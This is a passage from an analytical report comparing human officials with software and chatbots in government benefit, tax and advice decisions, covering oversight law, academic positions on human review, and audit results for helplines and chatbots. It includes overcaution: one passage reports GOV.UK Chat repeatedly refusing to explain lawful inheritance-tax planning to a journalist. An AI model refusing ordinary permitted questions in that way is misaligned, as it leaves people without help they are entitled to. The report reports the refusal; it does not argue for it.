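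The EU's AI Act also regulates the systems. Its high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, and Nowak (2026) quotes this category in *AllotNet* when discussing humanitarian aid. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. It doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output, although two people must confirm some biometric identifications. For benefit decisions, a human on the loop may be enough.

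These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include benefits software. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date for the sections that contain Article 14. Until then, an agency that cites Article 14 as its reason for human oversight is preparing for a future duty, though Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

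### Rules with and without discretion

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since loosened the rules on automated decisions. Organisations can now automate many significant decisions if they inform the person, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. For these decisions, the law now requires human involvement only afterwards, and only if the person objects.

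Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, so the change affects disability benefits less than decisions based on income. But the Social Security Act 1998 has long allowed computers to make many British benefit decisions if an official is responsible for their operation. If the Department for Work and Pensions leaves refusals to its staff, much of that caution is probably its own choice.

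In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act generally allows a fully automated decision only where another legal provision permits it and the official would have no discretion or margin of judgement. A fixed payment for everyone with two young children could qualify, but a payment that an official "may" grant in cases of hardship could not, because the official has to decide what counts as hardship and then whether to pay. Social benefits have a separate, looser rule, which permits full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.

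Section 35a suits rule-based automation well, but it excludes many of the decisions for which an agency might want a language model, such as those that require reading a long account of what happened. Officials are likely to disagree most in cases that need judgement, so human performance may be poor there, although the usual argument for excluding these cases is that judgement needs a person. A decision that needs no judgement can still be wrong if it relies on incorrect records.

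New York's LOADinG Act, which the governor signed in December 2024, originally barred state agencies from using automated decision systems to deliver public assistance without continuing, meaningful human review. This applied even where the rules left officials no discretion, so staff would have had to review simple calculations as well as hard cases. Amendments in early 2025 narrowed the law, mainly to disclosing tools used in employment decisions and keeping an inventory of AI systems. The 2024 text is still a useful example of a strict rule, but it doesn't reliably show what New York agencies must do now.

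### Who pays for wrong advice

American courts refuse to hold the government to its employees' bad advice, so a person who follows it can lose money. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder with a disability pension asked a government employee how much he could earn without losing it. The employee gave him an out-of-date rule. The welder took on extra work as a school bus driver, earned too much under the current rule and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

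The Supreme Court refused to make the government pay. Under the Constitution, the Treasury can pay out money only as Congress has authorised, and Congress had not authorised a pension for someone who earned that much. If bad advice could create a right to payment, an employee's mistake could in effect change the law. The Court also worried that agencies would give the public less information if they were liable for mistakes. That could happen, but under the ruling the person who tried to check the rule bears the loss, and the agency has little financial reason to correct its answers. If Eldridge had appealed and won, he would have received his missing payments.

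Canadian taxpayers have a similar problem. Rotfleisch's *Why taxpayers cannot rely on advice from the CRA* describes an incorporated truck driver who relied on wrong information from the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA). The Tax Court dismissed the appeal because it couldn't grant relief from the law. However, the agency can waive penalties and interest if its information was wrong, according to Mondaq's *Taxpayer reassessed for acting on information given to him by the CRA*. Someone who followed bad advice and owes $4,000 in tax and $600 in penalties and interest may avoid paying the $600, but still owes the $4,000.

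The CRA has told Parliament that callers misled by its staff can use the complaint processes mentioned in its Taxpayer Bill of Rights. But the Western Standard reports that judges have ruled that this document grants no actual rights. Customers misled by a private company may have more recourse. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's statements.

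The reasoning in the Richmond and Canadian tax cases doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine gave the wrong answer, so replacing helpline staff with a chatbot probably wouldn't make an agency pay for many more mistakes. Fear of liability is therefore a weak reason to avoid one. A chatbot could even help a misled taxpayer who asks the CRA to waive a penalty, because a saved transcript is better evidence than the memory of a phone call.

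## Three positions on the human in the loop

The law seldom requires an official to approve every determination, so agencies often have to decide for themselves whether to require it. Some people want a person to make every consequential decision. Others would compare the software with the officials it would replace, and automate wherever the software does better. A third group criticizes both positions. They think human review usually gives false comfort, and want agencies to prove that the software and its oversight work before using either.

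### A person should decide

Many governments endorse some version of this view, at least in their ethics guidelines. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay. In the version it describes, people review important AI decisions and have the final say.

One argument for a human decision is that some cases are unusual. Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix in advance what matters (such as a minimum total of wages), from standards, which leave that to the decision-maker (such as "good cause" for quitting). No legislature can foresee every reason for leaving a job, so a program with a fixed list of reasons will mishandle any that aren't on it. Ben Green reports in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that Citron made this argument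 in 2008 and thought agencies could automate rules but needed people to apply standards. The argument gives no reason to have an official do rule-based work such as adding up wages.

The legal scholar Huq criticises this position in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) but begins with a story that supports it. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

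Huq replies that one rescue is little evidence about the total number of errors, and cites studies in which probation officers made risk scores less accurate by overriding them. Reviewing only refusals doesn't solve this. The people who appeal may be wealthier or better informed, and some will lie, so the reviewer has to distinguish people who were wrongly refused, like Catherine Taylor, from the "Elizabeth Taylors", who were correctly refused but argue well. Huq would rather fix the faulty data, which also helps people who never complain.

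This is a good argument against relying on reviewers to catch errors, but Huq takes it too far. He writes that when the law lists the facts that count, a claimant's new facts will rarely matter. But in Taylor's case a listed fact was false, and the person concerned is often the only one who knows that. She needed a way to correct the record. The software Huq had in mind in 2020 mostly made predictions from fixed data and couldn't read her explanation. A language model can, and it can also read an account of quitting that no programmer foresaw, so Citron's objection to fixed rules doesn't directly apply to it. An agency would still have to test whether it judges such accounts well.

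A second argument is that an official who has to explain a refusal in writing may notice that the evidence doesn't support it, and the claimant learns what to dispute on appeal. Nevada's plan for its unemployment appeals shows how AI could weaken this safeguard. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agrees with the tool's recommendation just signs it, but one who disagrees has to revise the document, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. This gives the referee an incentive to agree, and the claimant may receive reasons that nobody has thought through.

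Huq answers that governments often act without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that people build their reasons into software when they design it. But a general account of how a program works won't tell a worker why the agency rejected her safety complaint. A language model can write her a specific explanation, though it may not describe what actually caused the result. Officials also rationalise decisions after the fact. For an appeal, it matters more whether the stated reasons fit the evidence and the law than whether they caused the decision, and a judge can check that fit regardless of who or what wrote them.

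People also want someone to be answerable. A supervisor can question, retrain or dismiss an official, but it makes no sense to discipline a program. Huq points out that people choose the training data, what the software predicts and how to tune it, so no decision is purely a machine's. He thinks people are really asking for a human to get involved after the machine has classified them. That could make it easier to trace the decision to someone, but the manager who deployed the software is also answerable and usually has more power to fix it.

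Huq also considers the argument that human decisions limit how often a government can use its powers, because they are slow and expensive. An agency that needs an investigator for every fraud accusation can't easily accuse tens of thousands of people. Huq accepts that this limit could be worth having in some areas, such as the use of lethal drones. In a benefits agency, though, it would also slow payments to people who are entitled to them.

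The remaining argument is about respect. Some people believe that a person deserves to be judged by another person, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. If they are right, evidence that machines are more accurate can weaken the case for a human decision but can't refute it.

### Use whichever does better

In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that an agency should ask whether software or officials will work better, not whether software is perfect, because officials aren't perfect either. In a companion paper, *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022), they describe the failings of human decision-makers, including fatigue, poor memory, racial bias and a tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. They note that decisions on American disability benefits differ markedly from one official to another. Software can apply one approach everywhere, and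 correcting it may be easier than retraining thousands of staff.

Some of their examples are weaker evidence, including the Bay of Pigs invasion and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which they acknowledge AI might not have prevented. Disasters like these show that people can make terrible group decisions, but tell us almost nothing about how well an adjudicator assesses a claim.

Their conclusion is more cautious than this list of failings suggests. Coglianese and Lai set four preconditions for automation, and say that an agency should avoid it if any of them isn't even minimally met:

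1. The agency has the money, staff and computing resources to build, test and oversee the system.
2. It can define the goal precisely, including any trade-offs. "Fairness" is too vague, because the software needs a mathematical target.
3. It has plenty of relevant data from similar past cases.
4. The data match the people the system will judge. A model trained in a stable economy may fail in a pandemic, although human judgement can fail then too.

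They wrote these conditions for software that an agency trains for a particular task. A language model is already trained, so an agency can start using one without a mathematical goal or a large set of past cases. But the agency still needs a clear idea of the right answer, and enough cases with known answers, to find out whether the model is any good.

An agency that meets them should then compare the software with its present process. Coglianese and Lai would look at accuracy, speed, cost and consistency, then at the effects on the people who use the service and on everyone else. A mediocre chatbot could be a big improvement for someone who would otherwise wait hours on the telephone. The postal service might accept a few more sorting mistakes in return for large savings, but a regulator shouldn't make that trade when looking for safety risks on oil rigs, so they want agencies to decide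 case by case.

Delay also counts in the comparison. *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, in The Regulatory Review, cites an estimate from early 2022 that the American tax agency still had as many as 35 million returns from 2021 to process. The agency was trying to hire up to 10,000 people to deal with them.

In *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*, Pahlka (2024), a former US deputy chief technology officer, gave a Senate committee a more practical version of the argument. She said that in many government services "the status quo is frankly not worth protecting". She cited the high error rate in food-stamp decisions and considered the cases stuck in backlogs even worse. While working on California's unemployment system during the pandemic, she found close to 10,000 pages of regulations. One claims processor there kept calling himself "the new guy" after 17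 years in the job.

Pahlka wanted Congress to use AI to simplify the rules. She didn't conclude that agencies should hand those 10,000 pages to an AI system. She warned that poor use of AI could make a bad situation worse, and that letting algorithms manage rules too complicated for people to follow would be dangerous. She also pointed out that a medical AI system developed at one hospital can perform very differently at another, or at the same hospital once its patients change. An agency that compares how well its software and staff perform only once, before launch, may therefore be relying on an outdated result a year later.

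Critics object that this approach leaves too much out of the comparison. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that flaws in human decisions do not imply that machines would decide better, and that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. Narayanan (2025), in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, writes that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". The same fraud score can prompt a polite phone call in one agency and an automatic demand for repayment in another.

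Coglianese and Lai can reply that their comparison includes effects on users and society, so a careful agency would notice the difference between a phone call and a demand for money. But these effects are harder to measure than processing time, and an agency under pressure will be tempted to compare only what is easy to count.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that the open-ended text language models produce has no settled standard of correctness. A summary can leave out the fact that should have decided the case even if every sentence in it is true. This is a serious problem for tools that summarise or analyse, but less serious for a determination, which experts can check by deciding the case again.

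### Prove that the oversight works

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about human oversight of government algorithms. About half restrict only decisions made "solely" by machine, so having an official sign every decision may be enough to comply. Others call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none of them defines "meaningful".

Green argues that most research shows people are poor at recognising when software is wrong. Policies still treat human review as a reason to allow the software. Agencies can then adopt software they don't trust enough to use alone, and let the reviewer take the blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a bad facial recognition match, the police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation. The chief had also admitted that the system misidentified people about 96% of the time.

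Reviewing software's decisions may be harder than making them. Agencies usually buy software because it outperforms their staff in some way, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green also finds a contradiction in a 2016 Wisconsin ruling that let judges consider a risk score in sentencing. The court praised such scores for improving decisions, which they can do only by changing some of them, but it upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score.

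Green would make agencies justify the software in writing before they use it. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be off limits however accurate the software was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how well the software has performed in rigorous tests:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
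| **Software is trustworthy** | Software decides, mostly or alone | People decide; software helps only if research shows a benefit |
| **Software is not trustworthy** | People decide; software helps only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If people and software were to work together, the agency would have to test them together, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the staff who do the job. It would publish the results and get approval from the public or an elected body, much as city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

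Green therefore accepts some automation, and warns that for simple decisions and well-tested software, too much human involvement could make decisions worse. Coglianese and Lai hold a similar view. The main difference is that Green also wants evidence about the reviewer. Coglianese and Lai would let an agency's managers judge whether the software is an improvement, whereas Green would give outsiders a veto.

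Two papers from 2026 apply similar criticisms to newer systems. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims companies make to look greener than they are. They trace the image of a loop to control engineering, where a sensor reading leads to an adjustment, the sensor takes a new reading, and an operator can step in. In a benefits decision, information goes in and a result comes out, with no loop. They suggest asking what effect the person has on the decision and what evidence shows that effect. If an agency can't answer, its claim to have a human in the loop tells the public only that a person is employed there.

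Relins and Birks study policing, but expect the same problems in other public services. To build a traditional model for one task, developers had to define the task, collect examples with correct answers and measure the errors, so they did much of the safety work in the process. An officer can put a language model to a new use just by writing a prompt, without anyone having to measure the errors. Police guidance relies on expert evaluation and human oversight to make up for this, but Relins and Birks argue that both rest on assumptions that no longer hold. They recommend pausing operational use of language models in policing until there is enough evidence. They also recommend an independent national organisation to produce that evidence.

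A pause protects people from the model's mistakes but doesn't help those whom officials wrongly refuse in the meantime. Pahlka worried that even harmless uses, such as reading handwriting on envelopes, would have to go through procedures meant for dangerous ones. Green's scheme would apply only to high-stakes decisions. Green notes that an agency can turn down an algorithm and still reform its present process, but the scheme doesn't require that reform. An agency could comply by doing nothing and never find out how often its officials err.

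The case for a pause therefore depends on whether the national organisation uses the time to gather evidence. The case is stronger for police intelligence reports, which are hard to score, than for benefit claims, which an agency can test on closed cases.

### Where they disagree

Much of the dispute comes down to five questions:

1. **How often do officials make mistakes?** The more they make, the weaker the case for leaving decisions to them, and the more a pause costs.
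2. **How often does AI make mistakes on the same cases?** A good average across other tasks isn't enough.
3. **Do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?** If they catch most of them and add few of their own, Green's main objection fails. If they don't, a human in the loop mainly adds cost and delay.
4. **Does each machine mistake do more harm than a human one?** If it does, software with a lower error rate could still be worse.
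5. **Does a human decision matter even when it is less accurate?**

Evidence can settle the first four questions, at least for a particular task and system, but not the fifth, because two people could agree on every error rate and still disagree about what an agency owes the person it judges.

### When the human is less accurate

In the earlier example, officials wrongly refuse 90 of every 1,000 claimants and the software would wrongly refuse 60. If the software also makes no more wrongful grants than the officials do, anyone who still prefers human decisions has to say what the 1,000 claimants get in return for 30 more wrongful refusals.

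One position is that a human decision-maker can treat people as individuals. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, describes individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases, and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, contrasts predictive algorithms, which draw their authority from patterns in a population, with the traditional effort in law to understand the individual.

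Huq tests this idea with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time. Someone in another room who knows this can guess that it is blue now and will probably be right, but they would make the same guess if it were another colour. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has a different kind of evidence, because she would have seen another colour if the screen had been showing one.

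An agency could make the same kind of guess about a worker. If 90% of the people who left a certain employer had quit without good cause, the agency could refuse all of them and be right 90% of the time. But it would have refused this worker whatever had happened to her. Huq thinks such evidence is fine for predictions but worse for deciding who is responsible for a past event, because people have less reason to behave well if their behaviour doesn't affect the result. He regards this weaker incentive as the government's problem rather than the worker's. But the worker also seems to have a fair complaint, since nothing she did or said could have made a difference.

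Her complaint, however, is about the evidence, whoever or whatever makes the decision. An official could refuse her because of the same 90%, and a language model could read her testimony. The argument therefore counts heavily against using a risk score to decide that someone committed fraud, but much less against software that examines what the claimant and the employer said, provided the agency has checked that the result changes when the facts do.

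Another answer is that people want to be heard by someone. Huq cites research by Tom Tyler and others suggesting that people obey the law more readily when they feel an official has listened to them, though later researchers have challenged it. He also doubts that a human decision is always more dignified. A hurried stranger may dislike the claimant, and people on welfare often face contempt. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Some claimants would surely prefer a machine and others a person, which is a reason to let them choose rather than impose either on everyone.

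The case for a human is stronger when a decision blames someone. A finding of fraud is an accusation, and it seems reasonable to want it made by someone who understands what it means to be accused. Huq concedes that machines may be unsuitable for allocating blame, and he excludes decisions with an ethical component from the ones they should make. In some of those decisions, reasonable people disagree about the right answer, as when an official must decide whether a family's hardship is severe enough for an exception. Calling the human "less accurate" means little in such cases, and who has the authority to choose matters more.

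Officials can also show mercy. Huq replies that nobody has a right to mercy, so mercy can't support a right to a human decision. An agency might still want to allow mercy, but it could do so by letting officials make exceptions after the software has decided.

The case against all of this is that the 30 people deserve respect too, and a letter signed by a human does little to console someone who has lost the rent money. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticizes debates about oversight for concentrating on the official who uses the AI instead of on whether the person judged can understand and question the decision. A clear letter, a chance to correct the facts and an official to talk to would help that person a lot, and none of them requires an official to approve every case.

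Approval may not provide the respect that is supposed to justify it. A Nevada referee who spends five minutes on a recommendation is hardly giving the worker the attention that Binns has in mind. Binns also warns that human judgement may be applied unevenly, so that some people get individual attention and others don't. An agency that takes respect seriously would do better to give a proper hearing to people who are accused of fraud, or whose cases depend on a judgement about values, than to spend the same staff time on thousands of approvals.

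For a routine claim under fixed rules, a human decision seems to offer nothing that would make up for more wrongful refusals. Huq proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, meaning one from software that doesn't rely on flawed data and meets ordinary professional standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his proposal more broadly, as a right to better decisions by humans or machines. That version is more useful to someone like Catherine Taylor, because it would let her complain about a careless official as well as a faulty database.

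## Answering citizens' questions: staff and chatbots compared

Helplines are a good place to start comparing officials with AI because people ask staff and chatbots many of the same questions, published guidance usually contains the right answer, and auditors can test both without putting anyone's benefits at risk. Some of the best recent evidence about staff comes from the Auditor General of Canada, who examined the Canada Revenue Agency's phone lines in 2025.

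### Canada's tax helplines

Between February and May 2025, the auditors made 167 test calls asking general questions, which staff could answer without opening a taxpayer's account. They also listened to 153 recorded calls from the public, 51 in each of three areas. The table shows the share of answers they judged accurate.

| | Test calls: general questions | Recorded calls: general questions | Recorded calls: questions about the caller's account |
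|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual taxes** | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| **Benefits** | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| **Business taxes** | 54% | 80% | 71% |

Many of the accurate answers left out something important. In the test calls, only 33% of the answers on benefits and 31% of those on business taxes were complete.

The widely reported 17% accuracy rate comes from a small sample. Only 50 of the 167 test calls concerned individual taxes, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025), so staff answered about eight or nine of them correctly. The true rate for questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, which is poor even at the top of that range. A month earlier, the agency had told a parliamentary committee that the 17% applied to all 167 calls, which made its staff look worse than the auditors had found.

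Staff did better in the recorded calls, probably because the public asked easier questions. Callers wanted to know what an error code meant or whether their child benefit application had gone through. About 45% of the recorded questions involved the agency's online account portal, and an employee can often read the answers to questions like these off a screen. Even in a general call, the caller might want another office's contact details, whereas every test call was about tax. To answer a general tax question, the employee has to find the right rule and then ask about any circumstances that change the answer.

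Chance may also explain some of the difference. About a fifth of all calls to the agency are general, and if the same was true of the recordings, each percentage in the middle column comes from only about ten calls. The pattern also doesn't hold for business taxes, where staff did worse on questions about accounts than on general ones.

### Why the agency's own checks looked better

Since 2019, the agency had reported accuracy above 87%, and its reviewers gave it 94% for the 2024–25 fiscal year. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because about 80% of calls concern the caller's own account. If staff answered 93% of those calls correctly but only 17% of general questions, their overall accuracy would still be 78%.

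The agency's reviewers were also lenient, especially about missing information. The auditors re-scored the calls from a sample of 51 reviews. The agency had rated every business call in the sample accurate and complete, but the auditors found 90% accurate and 50% complete. One reviewer passed a call after checking a single answer, although the employee's other answers were wrong. When reviewers did find a mistake, the agency did not correct what it had told the caller.

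Staff had little reason to spend time on a difficult question. Accuracy and completeness together made up 9% of an employee's performance score, while call length and keeping to the schedule made up 45%. In 2024–25, the agency spent over 130,000 hours reviewing calls, which led to only 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training, or less than half an hour per employee.

The agency received more than 32 million calls that year, and its staff answered about 10 million. It sent another 8.6 million to automated services without giving callers the option of speaking to a person. Callers who chose to speak to someone waited 31 minutes on average, twice as long as the year before. The agency aimed to answer 65% of calls within 15 minutes but did so for only 18%, and for only 5% in June 2025.

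The Canada Revenue Agency had also cut its telephone staff by 22% in a year. In the autumn of 2025 it kept or rehired about 1,250 people, and it reports that the share of callers it answered rose from 35% to more than 70%. That is a big improvement in access, but the figures don't measure whether the answers got better.

### Surprise visits to American tax offices

American staff also struggle with general tax questions. TIGTA (2026), the inspector general that audits the IRS, sent people on 91 unannounced visits to IRS offices that help taxpayers in person, where they asked one of three general questions. They received proper assistance in 61 visits, but the answer was wrong in 28 of those (46%), according to Bramwell (2026), in *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*.

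In another 19 visits, a greeter or other employee gave a quick reply that was wrong or incomplete. The remaining 11 visits ended at a security guard or a closed door. So employees gave an answer in 80 visits, and 47 of those answers were wrong or incomplete.

One question produced 20 of the 28 wrong answers. The inspector claimed to be filing jointly with a new spouse, whose refund the year before had gone towards unpaid taxes, and asked how to get a share of any refund the couple were owed now. The other two questions, about selling a home and a tax credit for college costs, produced four wrong answers each. Staff in different offices evidently had the same gap in their knowledge, so humans can also make correlated errors, which share a cause and affect many people at once. The result also depends heavily on TIGTA's choice of questions.

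The IRS requires staff to answer tax-law questions with a program that takes them through questions about the taxpayer's situation and then generates an answer, much like one of the programs the agency tested in 1989. In the 19 quick exchanges, employees didn't go through the program's questions thoroughly. Visitors might well have gotten better answers by using the program themselves, if they understood its questions.

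IRS telephone staff seem to do better, at least on some lines. TIGTA listened to 200 recorded calls from early 2025 and found that callers generally got accurate answers, according to Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*. But TIGTA also estimated that 18% of callers to one line and 34% to another didn't receive quality service, according to The Tax Adviser's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*. Those figures can include discourtesy as well as wrong answers, so they aren't error rates.

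### Canada's chatbots

The Canadian auditors also asked chatbots six tax questions, two from each area. Charlie, the tax agency's rule-based chatbot, got two right, while publicly available AI tools got five.

Six questions are enough to identify a bad chatbot, but not to show reliably which of two chatbots is better. A chatbot that was accurate 90% of the time would miss four or more out of six only about once in 800 tries, so Charlie was almost certainly worse than that on questions of this kind. But if Charlie and the public tools had been equally good, luck alone would have produced a gap this large about a quarter of the time. The auditors don't report asking telephone staff the same six questions, so their test doesn't show that the public tools beat the staff.

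The agency had reason to expect a poor result from Charlie. The chatbot had met an accuracy threshold of only 70% in internal testing, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). The agency has spent $18 million on Charlie since 2018.

Nobody outside the Canada Revenue Agency can tell how well the generative replacement is doing. A trial version was answering questions in spring 2025, and the agency expanded it that November. It had scored about 90% in tests before release, but the agency couldn't give an accuracy figure for real use, according to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025). In spring 2026, the agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reported that the chatbot had handled more than 657,000 questions in just over two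 months, but that figure doesn't show how often it misinformed people.

*Can you trust the CRA's AI-powered chatbot?* reports that the tax expert Joseph Devaney got one plainly wrong answer in nine conversations with the chatbot, which also had trouble with vague questions. A chatbot with 90% accuracy would make about one error in nine conversations, but a much less accurate one could easily do as well over so few.

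The Canadian government has published more about AI Answers, a separate chatbot that covers all federal departments, including the tax agency. It searches government websites, downloads the relevant pages and writes a short reply with links. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) tested it three times with visitors to government web pages and found it was 94% accurate in the summer of 2025, 95% that autumn (994 marked answers) and 96.7% the following winter (1,155 marked answers). Experts did most of the marking, but AI did 174 of the winter evaluations.

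A stricter standard would have lowered these scores, since only 80.5% of the answers in the autumn trial were fully correct and useful. As accuracy rose and the trials moved on to more complex topics, the share of positive feedback fell from 88% to 77% and then 65%. User satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for checking the answers. The Canada Revenue Agency had reported that 77% of its callers were satisfied, based on surveys of fewer than 2% of answered calls.

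Checking the chatbot's answers also revealed mistakes on the websites it used. The department that runs unemployment insurance discovered that its instructions for submitting forms were out of date. Some AI experts quoted by CFJC Today thought it was risky for the tax agency to use AI while its own staff gave such poor answers. But a chatbot that reads official pages doesn't get its answers from telephone staff, so correcting the pages would improve its answers more than retraining the staff would, though both would help callers.

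### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat is an AI assistant that answers questions using only the guidance on GOV.UK, the British government's main website. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a mobile app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%, which the service credits to its data scientists and better AI models.

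The Government Digital Service counts an answer as "accurate" only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, so one that deals correctly with only half of a question fails. The Canadian auditors marked accuracy and completeness separately. Their 33% for complete answers about benefits may therefore be more comparable to the British 90% than their 56% for accurate ones, though they were asking about another country's rules. The Government Digital Service was also marking its own product, using both experts and automated tools.

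In its first pilot, GOV.UK Chat sometimes failed to respond because of how people had phrased a question, so the team changed it to ask for clarification. It now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the answers it gives, then out of 100 such questions it would answer about 79 accurately and 9 inaccurately, and leave 12 unanswered. People who get no answer lose a few seconds and can telephone instead, but those who get an inaccurate answer may never realise that they need to.

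The government launched GOV.UK Chat for users of its mobile app in May 2026. Ruby Flanagan, a journalist at the consumer organisation Which?, then asked it some common tax questions. It repeatedly refused to explain how to reduce inheritance tax, even after she reworded the question. It answered a question about rental income fairly well, but didn't mention that landlords must choose between a £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses. It also left out new reporting rules for landlords who earn more than £50,000. When she asked about those rules directly, it explained them in detail.

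Her test is too small to yield an error rate, but it shows the risk of an incomplete answer. A landlord who has never heard of the new rules won't know to ask about them. A good telephone adviser would mention them, although the Canadian results suggest that many advisers wouldn't. The landlord would probably also bear the cost of a mistake. Which? thinks a chatbot's error is unlikely to get someone out of a penalty, because users see repeated reminders to check the app's answers.

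### Models answering from memory

Many people ask a general AI model about government services. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, tested 11 such models for the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation. They used an AI model to generate 22,066 questions with expected answers from GOV.UK pages. They tested seven models on 7,355 of the questions and four OpenAI models on 500, because of limited access. None of the models could search the web.

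To mark a reply, another AI model split it into separate claims and checked each one against the facts in the expected answer. The score combines two measures. Precision is the share of the reply's claims that the expected answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

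Suppose the expected answer has five facts and the model makes eight claims, five of which match those facts. Precision is 0.625, recall is 1 and the score is 0.77, even if the three extra claims are true. A score of 0.77 doesn't mean that 77% of answers were right, so it isn't directly comparable with the 90% for GOV.UK Chat.

Without sample answers to imitate, the models' average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. Their typical reply scored higher, but a minority of very bad ones pulled the averages down. GPT-5.2, for example, had a median score of 0.96 and an average of 0.81. Majithia and colleagues call this spread of low scores a "long tail".

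The Open Data Institute gives examples of bad answers. One model told a parent that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order, which is false and could have led to needless legal costs. Another told a pregnant woman that she could get a maternity grant in Scotland, where it isn't available.

The models each declined to answer less than 2% of the time, while GOV.UK Chat leaves 12% of the questions within its scope unanswered. An agency can design its chatbot to give no answer when its confidence is low, but someone using a general model gets an answer to nearly every question, and the bad answers look much like the good ones.

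The scores are a poor guide to how accurate AI is now, because newer models have since replaced the leading commercial ones tested, and a model that can look up the current guidance should do better than one working from memory. The method also has weaknesses, since an AI model wrote the expected answers and a small one did the marking. However, people checked samples of both and largely agreed with the marking.

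### New York City's business chatbot

Official sources don't guarantee good answers. New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand city rules. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that it was telling people to break the law. According to the chatbot, employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that it made mistakes but kept it online. In early 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, who had called it unusable, decided to shut it down to save money.

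Reporters publish the worst answers they find, so these examples don't show how often the chatbot was wrong. But they show that a chatbot's errors can harm people who have never used it. An employer who believed the answer about tips would gain money at the waiters' expense. The employer would have no reason to complain, and the waiters might never learn where the idea came from, so the city couldn't rely on user complaints to find such errors.

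The chatbot used technology from 2023, so its failures are weak evidence of how a current model would answer the same questions. Keeping it online for almost two years after those reports was a management failure, which better technology doesn't prevent. The IRS has been similarly careless. MeriTalk reports that the agency expanded chat services for people with tax debts or missing returns without reliable data on how well those services worked. CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* reports that TIGTA's auditors found 29 inadequate chatbot responses and 44 keywords or questions that the chatbot couldn't handle properly.

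### Asking both the same questions

The best government chatbots score between 90% and 97%, while staff scored between 17% and 56% in the Canadian test calls and 54% in the American visits where they gave proper assistance. These scores are not enough to conclude that chatbots are far better, because auditors chose the questions for the staff, whereas the public chose most of the questions for the chatbots, and many of those were probably easy. When Canadian staff answered general questions from the public, they scored between 50% and 89%. That is much closer to the chatbots' scores, but it is based on very few calls.

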